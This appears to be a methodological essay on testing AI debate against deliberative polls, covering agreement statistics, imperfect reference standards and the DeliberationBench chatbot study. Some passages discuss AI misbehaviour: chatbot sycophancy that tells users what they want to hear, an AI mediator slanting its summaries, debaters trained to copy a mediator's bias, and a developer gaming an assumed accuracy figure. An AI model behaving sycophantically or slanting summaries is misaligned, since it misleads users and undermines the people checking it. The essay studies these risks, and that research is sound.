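The Habermas Machine (2024), an AI system named after the philosopher Jürgen Habermas, goes further than managing the conversation and is designed to find common ground between people who disagree. *Can AI Mediation Improve Democratic Deliberation?* (Tessler, Evans and colleagues, 2025) explains how it works. Each member of a small group writes a short opinion on a question, such as whether to lower the voting age to 16. One language model drafts many possible group statements, such as 32. Another model predicts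 how much each person would agree with each draft and turns the predictions into rankings, which the system combines as in a ranked-choice election. Participants then rank the leading drafts themselves and critique the winner, and the system uses the critiques to produce a revised statement. The process takes about 15 minutes per question.

Participants endorsed the system's statements more than those of human mediators, and the system took seconds to write a statement while the mediators took several minutes. Groups were less divided afterwards. The initial statements weighted majority and minority opinions roughly in proportion to their support, but the revised statements gave minority opinions more weight than that. This may help a group compromise, but it is a drawback if the aim is to learn what the group thinks.

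The method for choosing a statement also affects the result. An earlier version of the system compared several methods, from one that gives everyone's preferences equal weight to one that considers only the person who agrees least. Suppose four people would rate "pay every adult $1,000 a month" at 7 out of 10 and a fifth would rate it at 1, while all five would rate "try the payment in a few cities first" at 5. The full payment has the higher average, 5.8 to 5.0, but a method that considers only the person who agrees least would choose the trial, because its lowest rating is 5 rather than 1.

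People can endorse the same group statement and still disagree on the original question. All five people could endorse the trial, for example, while disagreeing about a national payment. A researcher who wants to compare the result with a debate verdict should therefore repeat the original question in a private survey after the mediation.

### When AI helps produce the standard for AI debate

AI facilitation creates a special problem because the facilitator may make the same errors as the debaters. Suppose participants with neutral human facilitators would finish at 5.0 on the monthly payment. An AI mediator summarises the case for the payment slightly more persuasively than the case against it, and they finish at 5.6. The debaters come from the same model and have the same leaning, so the judges also finish at 5.6. The two results match, but both are 0.6 higher than they would have been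 without the leaning.

The arrangement is also partly circular, because the organisers would need some way to supervise the mediator and might use debate to do it. If the mediator leaves a good objection out of its summary, the person who raised it may notice, but others may never know they missed it. Training could make the problem worse, since rewarding debaters whenever the judges matched an AI-mediated result would teach the debaters to reproduce the mediator's habits.

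The risk is greater when the AI answers factual questions, summarises opinions or drafts conclusions than when it only keeps time, because those tasks give it more ways to favour an argument. Choosing a mediator from a different developer should help, though models trained on similar text can still share mistakes. The researcher could also give a random half of the groups human facilitators and human-written material. If those groups finish at 5.0 and the AI-assisted groups at 5.6, the researcher should use 5.0 as the main standard for the debate.

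### What the safeguards can detect

| Safeguard | What it can detect or prevent | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Assigning facilitators at random and rotating them | Differences between facilitators' effects on their groups | A bias that all the facilitators share |
| Recording facilitators' views beforehand | Movement toward the facilitator's own opinion | Other influences, such as cutting off slow speakers |
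| Approval of the briefing by opposing sides | A slant that either side notices | Mistakes that both sides believe |
| Two expert panels, assigned at random | Dependence on the choice of experts | Mistakes that both panels make |
| A private final survey | Misreporting, and pressure at the moment of voting | Pressure that has already changed someone's mind |
| Human and AI facilitators, assigned at random | A bias found only in the AI-run groups | A bias that people and the AI share |

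### Separating facilitators from groups

If one facilitator's group moves a long way toward supporting the payment, the cause may be the facilitator or an unusually persuasive supporter in the group. To distinguish these causes, each facilitator has to lead several randomly assigned groups on the same question. Here are invented results for twelve groups, with each group's average shift on a scale from 0 to 10.

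| Facilitator | Shifts of the three groups | Average shift | Variance between groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anna | 0.1, 0.3, 0.8 | 0.4 | 0.13 |
| Boris | 0.6, 1.3, 1.4 | 1.1 | 0.19 |
| Clara | 0.0, 0.1, 0.8 | 0.3 | 0.19 |
| David | 0.3, 0.5, 1.0 | 0.6 | 0.13 |

The group variance is the average of the last column, 0.16. The variance of the four facilitators' averages is 0.127, but some of this is luck, because even identical facilitators would lead different groups. With three groups each, luck contributes about 0.16/3 = 0.053. The estimated facilitator variance is therefore

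0.127 − 0.053 ≈ 0.073

and facilitators account for 0.073 / (0.073 + 0.16), or about 31%, of the total.

This is close to the share in São Tomé, but twelve groups are too few to be confident about it. If the facilitators had no effect, chance would still produce differences this large about one time in seven. The researcher should check the recordings of Boris's groups before blaming him.

With the variances above, four facilitators who lead three groups each would give the overall average shift a standard error of about 0.18. Twelve facilitators with one group each would reduce it to 0.14, because one unusual facilitator would matter less, but the researcher could no longer separate the effects of facilitators from those of groups. The Tanzanian researchers had this difficulty because each facilitator led only one session on each topic. Six facilitators with two groups each would be a reasonable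 compromise, with a standard error of 0.16. Each facilitator's groups would have to meet at different times, which is easier to arrange online than over a single weekend in Dallas.

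## Calculating agreement when the deliberated view may be wrong

The most obvious measures of agreement between debate verdicts and deliberated views on the same questions can be high even when the debates had no effect. Even a better measure compares the verdicts with deliberated views that are sometimes wrong, so the researcher has to allow for errors in both.

### Comparing shifts instead of final views

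If two groups start with the same opinions and neither procedure changes anyone's mind, their final views match perfectly. Final views can also match closely when people do change their minds. Here are invented average ratings of five policies, on a scale from 0 to 10.

| Policy | Baseline | After deliberation | After debate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lower the corporate tax rate | 2.0 | 2.4 | 1.8 |
| Pay every adult $1,000 a month | 3.5 | 3.2 | 3.8 |
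| Adopt ranked-choice voting | 5.0 | 5.5 | 4.9 |
| Build new nuclear plants | 6.5 | 6.1 | 6.7 |
| Make election day a holiday | 8.0 | 7.8 | 7.8 |

The last two columns have a correlation of 0.97 because people liked the holiday far more than the corporate tax cut before the experiment began. Debate and deliberation moved people in opposite directions on four of the five policies, and the correlation between the two sets of shifts is −0.66.

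A researcher should therefore compare the shift from debate with the shift from deliberation on each question. Correlation alone isn't enough, because it ignores the size of the shifts. If every debate moved opinion a tenth as far as deliberation did, in the same direction, the correlation would still be 1. The researcher should also report how far the judges were from the deliberated view before and after the debate. In the table, they start an average of 0.36 points away and finish 0.48 points away, so the debates moved them further from the deliberated view on average.

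Comparing shifts creates a new problem if the same people judge the debate and then deliberate. Suppose Maria's usual rating of the monthly payment is 5, but she ticks 3 by mistake in the baseline survey. If she answers 5 after the debate and 5 again after the weekend, that one mistake produces two matching shifts of two points, even though her view hasn't changed. Asking for the baseline rating twice, a week apart, and using a different answer to calculate each shift would largely solve this.

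### More questions or more judges?

A correlation across questions treats each question as one data point. Hewitt and colleagues compared chatbot conversations with deliberative polls on 65 proposals. If a study of that size found a correlation of 0.40, the 95% confidence interval would run from about 0.17 to 0.59. With thousands more judges, the study would measure each shift more accurately, but it would still have only 65 data points.

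Even 65 overstates the number of independent data points, because the proposals covered only 12 topics and some were nearly identical. Three of them asked about ranked-choice voting, for local, state and congressional elections. Anyone who hears a good argument for it will probably change all three answers. If each topic counts as a single data point, the interval around 0.40 runs from −0.23 to 0.79, which includes zero. The right interval is somewhere between this one and the one based on 65 data points. A researcher can estimate it by recalculating the correlation thousands of times, each time drawing 12 whole topics at random with repeats allowed. A new study would do better to ask two questions on each of 30 topics than five on each of 12.

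Using too few judges per question will make debate look less like deliberation than it is. *Why many studies of individual differences with inhibition tasks may not localize correlations* (Rouder, Kumar and Haaf, 2023) describes a similar problem in psychology experiments where each person completes repeated trials of two tasks. Too few trials per person make the correlation between the tasks too low, while too few people make it imprecise. A study with many people but few trials per person therefore gives a precise estimate that is too low. In a comparison of debate with deliberation, the questions correspond to the people, and the judges of each question correspond to the trials.

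### Agreement on yes-or-no questions

Some experiments record only a yes or a no. Call an answer right if it is the one that full consideration would support, either for one person or for a majority of the public, depending on the claim the researcher is testing. Let *a* be the share of debate verdicts that are right and *b* the share of deliberated views that are right. With only two options, the procedures agree when both are right or both are wrong. If their errors are independent, so that a mistake by one tells us nothing about whether the other is mistaken,

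agreement = *ab* + (1 − *a*)(1 − *b*)

Suppose *a* is 0.80 and *b* is 0.85. Both are right on 68% of questions and both are wrong on 3%, so they agree on 71%. A researcher who treated the deliberated view as the truth would put the debates' accuracy at 71%, nine points too low. Rearranging the formula corrects this:

*a* = (agreement − (1 − *b*)) / (2*b* − 1)

Here that gives (0.71 − 0.15) / 0.70, or 0.80.

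Nobody knows *b*, so the researcher has to assume a value. If *b* is 0.95, the same 71% agreement implies that the debates were right 73% of the time. If *b* is 0.75, they were right 92% of the time, and if it is 0.70, they were right 103% of the time, which is impossible. Assuming that the deliberators were less accurate makes the debates look better. An AI developer could exploit this, so the researcher should choose the value of *b*, or a range of values, before seeing the results.

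Medical researchers use similar corrections when they know roughly how accurate their reference standard is. *Comparative diagnostic accuracy studies with an imperfect reference standard* applied two of them to an earlier study that had checked a cell test for precancerous changes in patients with HIV against biopsies. Treating the biopsy as perfect gave the cell test a sensitivity of 0.65. One correction raised this to 0.89 and the other lowered it to 0.50, though both used the same figures for the biopsy's accuracy. In simulations, the first correction did better when the test's errors were independent of the reference standard's, but it could give impossible values when fewer than 10% or more than 90% of people had the condition. Both corrections failed when the test and the reference standard tended to make the same mistakes.

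### When both procedures make the same mistakes

Let *e* be the share of questions on which the debate verdict and the deliberated view are both wrong. Then, whether or not the errors are independent,

agreement = *a* + *b* − 1 + 2*e*

If *a* is 0.80 and *b* is 0.85, *e* can be anything from 0 to 0.15, since the deliberators are wrong only 15% of the time.

| Both wrong (*e*) | Agreement |
|---|---|
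| 0 | 65% |
| 0.03 (independent errors) | 71% |
| 0.09 | 83% |
| 0.15 | 95% |

The debates are right 80% of the time in every row. Agreement rises by 30 percentage points only because the debates and the extended deliberation share more of their mistakes.

The same level of agreement can occur at very different levels of accuracy. If the procedures agree on 71% of questions and the deliberated view's accuracy, *b*, is 0.85, the debates' accuracy, *a*, could be anywhere from 56% to 86%. High agreement narrows the range, because *a* and *b* can't differ by more than the share of questions on which the procedures disagree. With 95% agreement and a *b* of 0.85, the debates must be right between 80% and 90% of the time, however much the errors overlap. This narrowing is the best argument for collecting a deliberated standard. But if *b* is only 0.60, the same 95% agreement means the debates are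 right between 55% and 65% of the time.

Very high agreement can also be a warning. If the two procedures err independently and both do better than chance, they can't agree more often than the deliberators are right. A researcher who believes that *b* is 0.85 and finds 95% agreement must conclude that the errors overlap or that *b* is higher.

The two procedures' errors will almost inevitably overlap somewhat because some questions are harder than others. Suppose both procedures are right 95% of the time on easy questions, while on hard ones the debates are right 65% of the time and the deliberators 75%. If half the questions are hard, the debates are right 80% of the time overall and the deliberators 85%. Even if their errors are independent within the easy and hard sets, the two procedures agree 74% of the time, compared with 71% if errors were independent across all questions.

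Shared framing adds to the overlap. The 2019 poll described the monthly payment as "cash grants", which may remind people of welfare. If people would have responded better to "dividend", the phrase "cash grants" could push judges and deliberators in the same wrong direction. Giving both groups the same wording and facts makes the comparison fair, but it also makes shared errors more likely.

Cues from political leaders can have the same effect. If one party's leaders support the payment and the other's oppose it, a judge and a deliberator who both follow the same party's leaders will give the same answer regardless of the arguments.

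One side of an issue may also be easier to argue. In *On a Danger of Deliberative Democracy*, Sunstein (2002) calls this a "rhetorical advantage" and suggests that people who want lower taxes or harsher sentences for drug offences may have it. If the argument "they're spending your money" is more persuasive than it deserves to be, it will probably work in both a ten-minute debate and the extended deliberation in Dallas.

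A researcher can test for some of these causes by changing what the procedures have in common. For example, half the debates could use the deliberators' fact sheet, and the other half could use one that different people wrote from different sources. If agreement is 83% with the shared fact sheet and 71% with the separate one, and the debates are equally accurate in both halves, the shared fact sheet accounts for six percentage points of shared error. To test for party cues, the researcher can check whether agreement is lower on questions the parties have said little about.

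### Correcting a correlation for noise

Ratings need a different correction. Random noise in either set of shifts weakens the correlation between them, and Hewitt and colleagues note that this probably made their own correlations too low. The standard correction, which the psychologist Charles Spearman introduced in 1904, divides the observed correlation *r* by the square root of the product of the two reliabilities:

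corrected correlation = *r* / √(reliability₁ × reliability₂)

Reliability here is the correlation between the shifts from two runs of the same procedure. If the observed correlation is 0.40, and the reliabilities are 0.60 for debate and 0.70 for deliberation, the corrected correlation is 0.40 / √(0.60 × 0.70), or about 0.62.

For debate, the researcher can estimate reliability by randomly splitting the judges of each question into two halves and correlating the halves' shifts. Because the full sample is more reliable than either half, a correlation of *h* between the halves gives a reliability of 2*h* / (1 + *h*) for the whole. For example, a correlation of 0.43 gives a reliability of 0.60. For a deliberative poll, the researcher should split the sample by table, because people at the same table influence one another.

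Running both procedures twice is better still. This gives four correlations between a debate run and a deliberation run, and *Accounting for Experimental Noise Reveals That mRNA Levels, Amplified by Post-Transcriptional Processes*, a study of yeast, shows how to combine them. The researcher multiplies the four together, takes the fourth root and divides by the square root of the product of the two reliabilities. The result doesn't depend on which run of each procedure counts as the first.

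The correction assumes that one procedure's errors are unrelated to the other's. *Corruption of the Pearson correlation coefficient by measurement error* (Saccenti, Hendriks and Smilde, 2020) explains that independent errors always weaken a correlation, while shared errors can strengthen or weaken it. Just as one mistake in preparing a blood sample can affect the measurement of every substance in it, a slanted fact sheet can skew both the debate and the deliberation.

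Suppose half the variance in each procedure's shifts comes from arguments that only that procedure used, and the effects of those arguments are uncorrelated between the procedures. Another quarter is noise, and the last quarter comes from a slanted fact sheet that both procedures used. The observed correlation is then 0.25, all of it due to the fact sheet. A second run of either procedure would use the same fact sheet, so the slant counts toward the reliability, which is 0.75. Correcting for unreliability raises the correlation to 0.33, when it should have been zero.

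Even with independent errors, the correction is unstable when reliability is low. When Rouder and colleagues simulated experiments with a true correlation of 0.80, the corrected values ranged from 0.38 to 1.72, and about 10% were above 1, which is impossible for a correlation. More advanced statistical models did better on average but were still imprecise. Their main advantage was quantifying the uncertainty in their estimates.

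The correction also widens the margin of error. In the example with 65 proposals, the interval goes from 0.17–0.59 to 0.27–0.91, before accounting for uncertainty about the reliabilities or for the small number of topics.

One safeguard is to report the result under several assumed reliabilities. *Coordinated outcome-wide analytic methodology for multi-wave analyses of the global flourishing study* does this for the association between people's sense of mastery over their lives and their later wellbeing. The association was 0.201 before correction, and rose to 0.287 with an assumed average reliability of 0.70, 0.365 with 0.55 and 0.502 with 0.40. Similarly, a correlation of 0.40 between debate and deliberation becomes 0.50 if both reliabilities are 0.80, and 0.80 if both are 0.50. A reader who sees only the corrected correlation of 0.80 might think that debate nearly reproduces deliberation.

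The corrected correlation estimates how closely the shifts would match if the researcher could run both procedures with unlimited numbers of people. The raw correlation is more relevant to someone acting on a verdict from a few dozen judges, because the noise affects their verdict too.

### Would a second panel reach the same result?

The reliability of deliberation therefore matters, but there is little direct evidence about it. Organisers rarely repeat a deliberative poll with the same materials and a fresh sample. The monthly payment was a topic at both the 2019 weekend in Dallas and the 2021 poll of post-secondary institutions. Comparing the opinion shifts in the two polls would be a useful start, but the participants were different and the pandemic had changed the policy debate in between.

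The small groups, or tables, within a poll are the closest thing to repeated runs, and averaging over them makes the poll's result more reliable than a single table's. Suppose the average shift on the payment varies across tables with a standard deviation of 0.8 points. With 40 tables, the standard error of the overall shift is about 0.13 points, and two such polls would differ by less than 0.35 points 95% of the time.

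This calculation leaves out anything that affects a whole event, such as an unusually persuasive expert or a news story that weekend. If those influences have a standard deviation of 0.3 points, two polls could differ by 0.9 points, and adding tables would barely reduce that gap. Splitting one poll by table can't reveal this variation, because both halves heard the same expert.

Parallel citizens' juries, which are smaller and shorter than citizens' assemblies, could show how much results vary between events. Roberts et al. (2020), in *Experts and evidence*, studied the choice of witnesses and evidence in three juries on onshore wind farms in Scotland. They warn that such bodies can be highly open to manipulation if organisers handle this choice badly. To measure reliability, parallel juries would need to hear the same evidence and answer the same private survey before and after. Reports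 of juries on health policy often give too little detail about method to show whether two juries differed because of their members or because of how the organisers ran them.

*Can Online Juries Make Consistent, Repeatable Decisions?* (Hu, Whiting and Bernstein, 2021) tested a narrower kind of reliability. Online juries discussed a case by text, then the same people met again under new pseudonyms to discuss a similar one. Because members didn't know they had met before, they couldn't repeat their earlier decision out of loyalty to the group. According to the legal news site JD Supra, the study had 1,403 participants and 259 trials.

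The researchers had expected chance events early in a discussion, such as who spoke first, to lead the same jury to different conclusions. Instead, juries were as consistent as individuals. This is encouraging, but it doesn't show whether a jury of different people would agree with the first one.

The best-known evidence on that question is less encouraging. In *Deliberating about Dollars*, Sunstein, Kahneman and Schkade (2000) studied mock juries deciding on punitive damages, the money a court orders a defendant to pay as punishment. Each juror chose an amount before deliberating with the others to reach a joint award. Deliberation made the awards even more erratic than the individual choices. The jury's award was usually higher than the median juror's initial choice, and in 27% of cases it was at least as high as the highest amount any of its members had chosen.

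Sunstein and colleagues attribute the increase to a rhetorical asymmetry, in which arguments for a higher award persuaded people more than arguments for a lower one. When jurors rated how severe the punishment should be instead of naming a sum, deliberation raised high ratings but lowered low ones. An error that always goes in one direction is especially dangerous for a reference standard, because a second panel will repeat it. If arguments for bigger numbers also win AI debates, the judges and the deliberators will agree on an inflated figure.

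The two jury studies are compatible because one jury can answer similar cases consistently and still differ consistently from a jury with different members. The studies also used different tasks. Dollar awards have no upper limit, so one juror who suggests $50 million can pull the discussion towards higher amounts. A researcher should therefore ask people to rate a $1,000 payment from 0 to 10 rather than ask how large the payment should be. Even then, discussion can push ratings away from the middle of a scale, as it did in the mock juries.

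With a budget for 500 deliberators, a researcher could run two polls of 250 on different weekends, with different facilitators and experts. If the two polls' shifts correlate at 0.55 across questions, the halves formula above puts the reliability of the combined result at about 0.71. This estimate would account for chance differences between events, and the standard would still be based on all 500 people. Travel and hotels would cost about the same as for a single poll, but the researcher would have to organise two events.

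### Using several imperfect standards

Medical researchers often have no perfect standard. *Diagnostic test evaluation methodology* (Umemneku Chikere, Wilson and colleagues, 2019) reviewed 209 articles on how to evaluate tests without one. Besides the corrections above, the main approach is to combine several imperfect tests.

Umemneku Chikere and colleagues report that discrepancy analysis, which rechecks only the cases where two methods disagree, is biased and that experts typically advise against it. Here, a researcher using it might ask a third group to spend a month on each question where the debate and the deliberative poll gave different answers. Using the earlier numbers, suppose debate and poll agree on 83 of 100 questions and are both wrong on nine of those. Debate is right on six of the remaining 17, and the third group identifies all six correctly. The researcher then credits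 debate with 89 right answers instead of the true 80, because nobody rechecked the nine shared mistakes. Rechecking a random sample of the agreements as well should reduce this bias.

Another option is to combine several tests into a composite standard, using a rule fixed in advance. For instance, a researcher could count a policy as supported only if a majority favored it both in a deliberative poll and after a month of individual reflection. The composite must exclude the debate verdict, because otherwise the verdict would be partly compared with itself. A third option is to let a panel of experts decide. This works better for a diagnosis than for the monthly payment, because economists and philosophers disagree about the payment too.

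The most ambitious method is the latent class model, which estimates how accurate every test is without treating any of them as the truth. The idea is easiest to follow with three procedures whose errors are independent, each of them right more often than not. Debate and the poll agree on 71% of questions, debate and individual reflection on 65%, and the poll and reflection on 67.5%. Under these assumptions, doubling an agreement rate and subtracting 1 gives the product of two terms, one for each procedure:

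2 × agreement − 1 = (2*a* − 1)(2*b* − 1)

The three results are 0.42, 0.30 and 0.35. Multiplying the two that involve debate and dividing by the third gives (2*a* − 1)² = 0.42 × 0.30 / 0.35 = 0.36. So 2*a* − 1 is 0.6, and debate is right 80% of the time. The same steps give 85% for the poll and 75% for reflection, and none of these calculations requires knowing the right answers.

The method gives badly wrong estimates if two of the procedures share errors. Suppose the true accuracies are unchanged, but debate and the poll are both wrong on 9% of questions, so they agree on 83%. The calculation then overestimates the accuracy of the two procedures that share errors, giving 88% for debate and 94% for the poll, and underestimates reflection at 70%.

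Real latent class models are more flexible because they let a test's sensitivity and specificity differ and can include shared errors. But three yes-or-no tests produce only eight combinations of results. *A review of methods for the analysis of diagnostic tests performed in sequence* explains that this is too few to estimate every test's accuracy and every possible overlap in their errors. The researcher has to assume some of these values. Umemneku Chikere and colleagues cite studies in which models with different assumptions about shared errors all fitted the data well but gave different accuracy estimates.

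Researchers also cannot rely on the data to identify which tests share errors. In *Detecting departures from the conditional independence assumption in diagnostic latent class models*, Okkaoglu, Welton and Jones (2024) simulated four tests, two of which tended to miss the same patients, in 504 scenarios. Standard checks identified the correct pair only 10% to 12% of the time and wrongly identified the other two tests 50% to 65% of the time. Models that did not account for the overlap usually overestimated the sensitivity of the two tests that shared errors, typically by about nine percentage points.

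Knowledge of how the tests work is a better guide to which ones share errors. *Different latent class models were used and evaluated for assessing the accuracy of campylobacter diagnostic tests* compared five tests for a gut infection on 623 patient samples. The best model allowed for shared errors among the three tests that used the same kind of chemical reaction. Keddie, Baerenbold and colleagues (2023), in *Estimating sensitivity and specificity of diagnostic tests using latent class models*, recommend allowing for shared errors even when researchers aren't sure they exist, because doing so reduced precision only slightly in their simulations. In AI debate, the obvious candidates for shared errors are procedures that use the same language model, fact sheet or question wording.

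### Do these methods work for questions of value?

The formulas apply to any set of yes-or-no answers, but their interpretation depends on what the answers have in common. A latent class model divides cases into the two hidden groups that best explain the pattern of results. In the campylobacter study, researchers have strong biological reasons to think that these groups are infected and uninfected patients. With policy questions, the groups could be policies that people would and wouldn't support on reflection. They could equally be policies that sound generous and policies that sound harsh, or policies that popular politicians support and policies that they oppose. In that last case, the model would fit just as well, but its "accuracy" would measure how closely each procedure's answers matched the politicians' positions.

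A laboratory can run five tests on one patient sample without changing it, but judging a debate can change the view a person later reaches through deliberation. If the researcher uses different people for each procedure, each question counts as only one case, and few studies will have 623 questions. Some questions may also have no single right answer.

These methods are therefore more useful for testing assumptions than for producing a single accuracy figure. A researcher can roughly estimate the overlap in errors by adding factual questions with known answers to both surveys. Suppose the debate judges are right on 80% of these questions, the deliberators are right on 85%, and both groups are wrong on 9%, three times the share expected if their errors were independent. Those figures are a reasonable starting point for the value questions, although people may share more or fewer mistakes about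 fairness than about facts. If the procedures agree on 83% of the value questions and *b* is 0.85, an overlap of 9% implies that the debates were right 80% of the time. An overlap of 3% would raise that to 92%, and an overlap of 12% would lower it to 74%.

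## Interpreting agreement and disagreement: chatbot conversations against four deliberative polls

No published study has compared AI debate verdicts with deliberated views. The closest evidence comes from DeliberationBench, in which Hewitt and colleagues tested whether a ten-minute conversation with a chatbot moves people's opinions in the same direction as a deliberative poll. A conversation with one chatbot that has no side to argue is not a debate, but anyone who runs the same test with AI debates will also have to decide what a match or mismatch with deliberated views means.

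### How the experiment worked

Hewitt and colleagues took 65 proposals from four polls that Stanford's Deliberative Democracy Lab ran. More than half are about AI chatbots themselves, such as whether they should be as human-like as possible.

| Deliberative poll | US participants | Subjects | Proposals |
|---|---|---|---|
| America in One Room, 2019 | 523 | Taxes and benefits, including the monthly payment | 9 |
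| America in One Room: Climate and Energy, 2021 | 962 | Emission targets and energy sources | 12 |
| America in One Room: Democratic Reform, 2022 | 582 | Ranked-choice voting and voting rules | 8 |
| Meta Community Forum, 2023 | 393 | How AI chatbots should behave | 36 |

In the experiment, 4,088 American participants each rated the proposals on one of 12 topics from 0 to 10, talked to one of six language models (GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Flash, Claude Sonnet 4, Grok 4, Llama 4 Scout or DeepSeek V3.1), and then rated the proposals again. Three quarters of the participants discussed their topic. The instructions encouraged them to treat the chatbot as a discussion partner, and they could edit a prewritten first message that asked it to help them explore their own views. Nobody told the chatbot to persuade them. On average, the conversations lasted ten minutes and participants sent 6.6 messages.

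The other quarter, the control group, talked to a chatbot about travel. Many of the proposals concern chatbots, so someone who enjoyed that conversation might become more relaxed about human-like chatbots without hearing any arguments for them.

### Opinions moved in similar directions

For each proposal, Hewitt and colleagues compared the average shift after the conversations with the average shift in the original poll. The two were positively associated for both the 29 proposals on US politics (*p* = 0.02) and the 36 on chatbots (*p* = 0.01). In the travel group, neither set showed a significant association (*p* = 0.46 and *p* = 0.26). The similarity between conversation and poll shifts also held within each party and, for the proposals on chatbots, among people with similar initial attitudes.

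The supplement charts the correlations without printing their values, but the *p*-values allow a rough estimate. If the tests treated every proposal as a separate data point, the correlations were about 0.43 for the political proposals and 0.42 for the proposals about chatbots. Squaring these figures suggests that the polls' shifts account for less than a fifth of the variation in the chatbots' shifts, though noise probably makes both correlations too low. If the tests instead allowed for similar proposals moving together, the correlations can't be calculated from the *p*-values.

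The travel group's nonsignificant result is weaker evidence than it looks because the group was a third the size of the other. Its average shifts were therefore about 1.7 times as noisy, which would have made a real association harder to detect. A direct test of whether the two groups' correlations differed would be more convincing than a significant correlation in one group and a nonsignificant one in the other.

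The conversations also moved people less than deliberation usually does. About 44% of participants said the chatbot had changed their views. Individual ratings changed by an average of 0.94 points on the political proposals and 1.30 on those about chatbots, compared with about two points in the 21 earlier polls that Luskin and colleagues examined. All these figures include some random variation in how people answer surveys.

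The six models had very similar effects on opinion, even though participants rated DeepSeek's model as accurate, compelling and enjoyable and rated GPT-5 significantly lower on most measures. This is reassuring if the shared influence is good, but it also means that replacing one company's debaters with another's may not remove a bias from AI debate.

### Disagreement changed differently

The average shift can be the same in both procedures even when different people moved. Suppose half the participants support the monthly payment and half oppose it, and average support falls by 0.5 points in both the poll and the conversations. In the poll, supporters might have come down by 1.5 points while opponents went up by 0.5, bringing the two sides two points closer together. In the conversations, supporters might have stayed where they were while opponents went down by 1, leaving the two sides one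 point further apart.

Hewitt and colleagues found that the gap between the average Democrat and the average Republican narrowed by 0.31 points in the polls (*p* = 0.02). After the conversations, it widened by 0.03 points, which is indistinguishable from no change. They had not planned this analysis in advance.

The standard deviation of people's ratings fell by 0.13 in the polls. After the conversations it rose by 0.11 on the political proposals and 0.10 on those about chatbots. The rise from the starting point was significant, but it was not significantly larger than in the travel group (*p* = 0.07), so the conversations may not have caused it.

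Deliberation may not have caused all of the fall in standard deviation in the polls either. *Beyond Polarization* found that in the 2023 Meta forum, the opinions of people who took the survey twice without deliberating also converged, by more than half as much as the deliberators' did. If the standard deviation started at 3 points, deliberation would have lowered it by only about 0.05 points.

Hewitt and colleagues suggest sycophancy, the tendency of chatbots to tell users what they want to hear, as a possible explanation for the divergence. Someone who disagrees with you at a deliberative poll will usually say so, whereas a chatbot may find reasons to support the view you already hold. Hewitt and colleagues did not test this explanation, and experiments elsewhere give it mixed support.

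In three experiments with 3,285 people, *Sycophantic AI increases attitude extremity and overconfidence* found that agreeable chatbots made political attitudes more extreme, mainly by presenting one-sided facts, and that disagreeable chatbots made them less extreme. But the agreeable chatbots were instructed to validate the user, and *AI Sycophancy and Decisions* (Conlon and Schwardmann, 2026) reports that standard models had no effect on attitudes in those experiments.

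Conlon and Schwardmann ran a broader experiment in which 1,500 people made decisions such as how to invest money or how much to share with a stranger. Their standard chatbot was sycophantic, giving 63% more arguments for the user's initial leaning than against it. It still brought the choices of people with opposite leanings closer together, by 0.22 standard deviations. Instructing the chatbot to be more sycophantic reduced this effect, but still did not push people further apart than having no chat. This is probably because the chatbot also told people things they hadn't considered.

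Sycophancy could therefore explain why chatbots reduce disagreement less than deliberation does, but it probably isn't enough to explain a rise in disagreement. A simpler explanation for the rise is that every conversation was different. Deliberators all read the same briefing, whereas one chatbot user might hear mostly about the cost of the payment and another mostly about poverty. If opinions started with a standard deviation of 3 points, random influences of this kind with a standard deviation of only 0.8 would raise it by about 0.11.

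A researcher could test the sycophancy explanation by using the design of the first of the three experiments on political attitudes. Participants in that experiment talked to a standard chatbot, one that validated their views, one that questioned them, or one that discussed cats and dogs (Hedrih, 2026, *Sycophantic chatbots inflate people's perceptions that they are "better than average"*). If sycophancy is the cause, the gap between the parties should narrow when people discuss the polls' proposals with the questioning chatbot.

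### The case for polls as a fair standard

Under the benchmark, an AI system should influence a user's views roughly as a deliberative poll on the same topic would have. Dale, de Font-Reaulx and Hewitt, in *AI is changing our minds. When is that a good thing?*, reject the simpler standard of leaving people's views alone. A company that rewarded its models for meeting that standard might end up with chatbots that stop people from changing their minds even when they want to.

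Hewitt and colleagues give three reasons for choosing deliberative polls. First, people who disagree about the monthly payment can still agree that a poll is a fair way to consider it, so nobody has to decide in advance which way opinion ought to move. The other two reasons are familiar arguments for deliberation. Participants learn facts and opposing views, and they change their minds mainly for reasons they recognise as good, which respects their autonomy.

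The last two reasons depend on how well the organisers run the poll. Dale and colleagues acknowledge that they assume opinion changes in polls come mainly from good influences such as information and reflection. They also have to assume that the opinions of a different random sample would not have changed in a dramatically different way.

Hewitt and colleagues list further limits. Someone has to choose what goes into the briefing, and no choice is completely neutral. The ideal of deliberation comes from Western liberal democracy, and other traditions may not share it. All the data are from the United States, and polls go out of date. An AI system might also influence people better than a poll does, for example by supplying an important fact that the briefing missed, and it would be wrong to penalise the system for doing so.

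### What a test of AI debate would need

The most important change is to replace the discussion partner with two systems that argue opposite sides and try to win, which makes them far more persuasive. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (2026), 56 elite debaters, including four world champions, shifted people's policy views by 8.3 percentage points after an average of eight hours of paid preparation, and AI shifted them by 4.6 points more. Two such systems might cancel each other out, or the one with the easier case might win by a wide margin. The chatbot experiment can't show which would happen.

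Having an opponent might also affect the spread of opinions. In *Divergent Paths to Depolarization*, people who argued for their own side against an AI system softened their positions more than people who wrote an essay. Every debate presents the judge with a case against her view, so debates may bring judges closer together even though the chatbot conversations did not. The researcher should therefore compare changes in the spread and in the gap between parties, as well as the average shift.

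The test needs a verdict from each judge, judges from the same population as the deliberators, and questions from recent polls. The Stanford poll on Colorado's AI law is from October 2025, and Meta's *2025 Industry-Wide Forum on AI Agents* (2026) describes another poll from November 2025, with 503 participants in India and the United States. Alice Siu said a larger forum would follow in 2026, according to Stanford FSI, the university's institute for international studies. All three concern AI, so a test on the monthly payment would need a new poll.

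A convincing test would also need about 47 independent questions to have an 80% chance of detecting a true correlation of 0.40 between the two sets of shifts. The four polls behind DeliberationBench covered only 12 topics, so researchers would have to combine results from several new polls.

Existing debate experiments, including those that Carro and colleagues ran on subjective questions with an AI judge, have no deliberated verdicts to compare with the quick ones. *Supporting Perspective Acquisition and Opinion Formation on Societal Issues* (2026) comes closer in one respect, because it recorded people's own opinions before and after they watched AI-generated debates on social issues, performed as Japanese rap battles. The six viewers changed their answers in 63 of 120 cases. In all 21 cases where they started out undecided, they took a position afterwards. Without a reference standard,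 we can't know whether they would have reached the same positions after a weekend of thought.

### Finding the cause of a mismatch

If the debates raise support for the monthly payment and a deliberative poll lowers it, the researcher should first check that the difference is larger than chance would explain. If it is, there are six likely causes, each with a test that can separate it from the others.

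| Possible cause | Extra test | Result that points to this cause |
|---|---|---|
| Different wording | Give new judges one of the two wordings at random | The shift depends on the wording |
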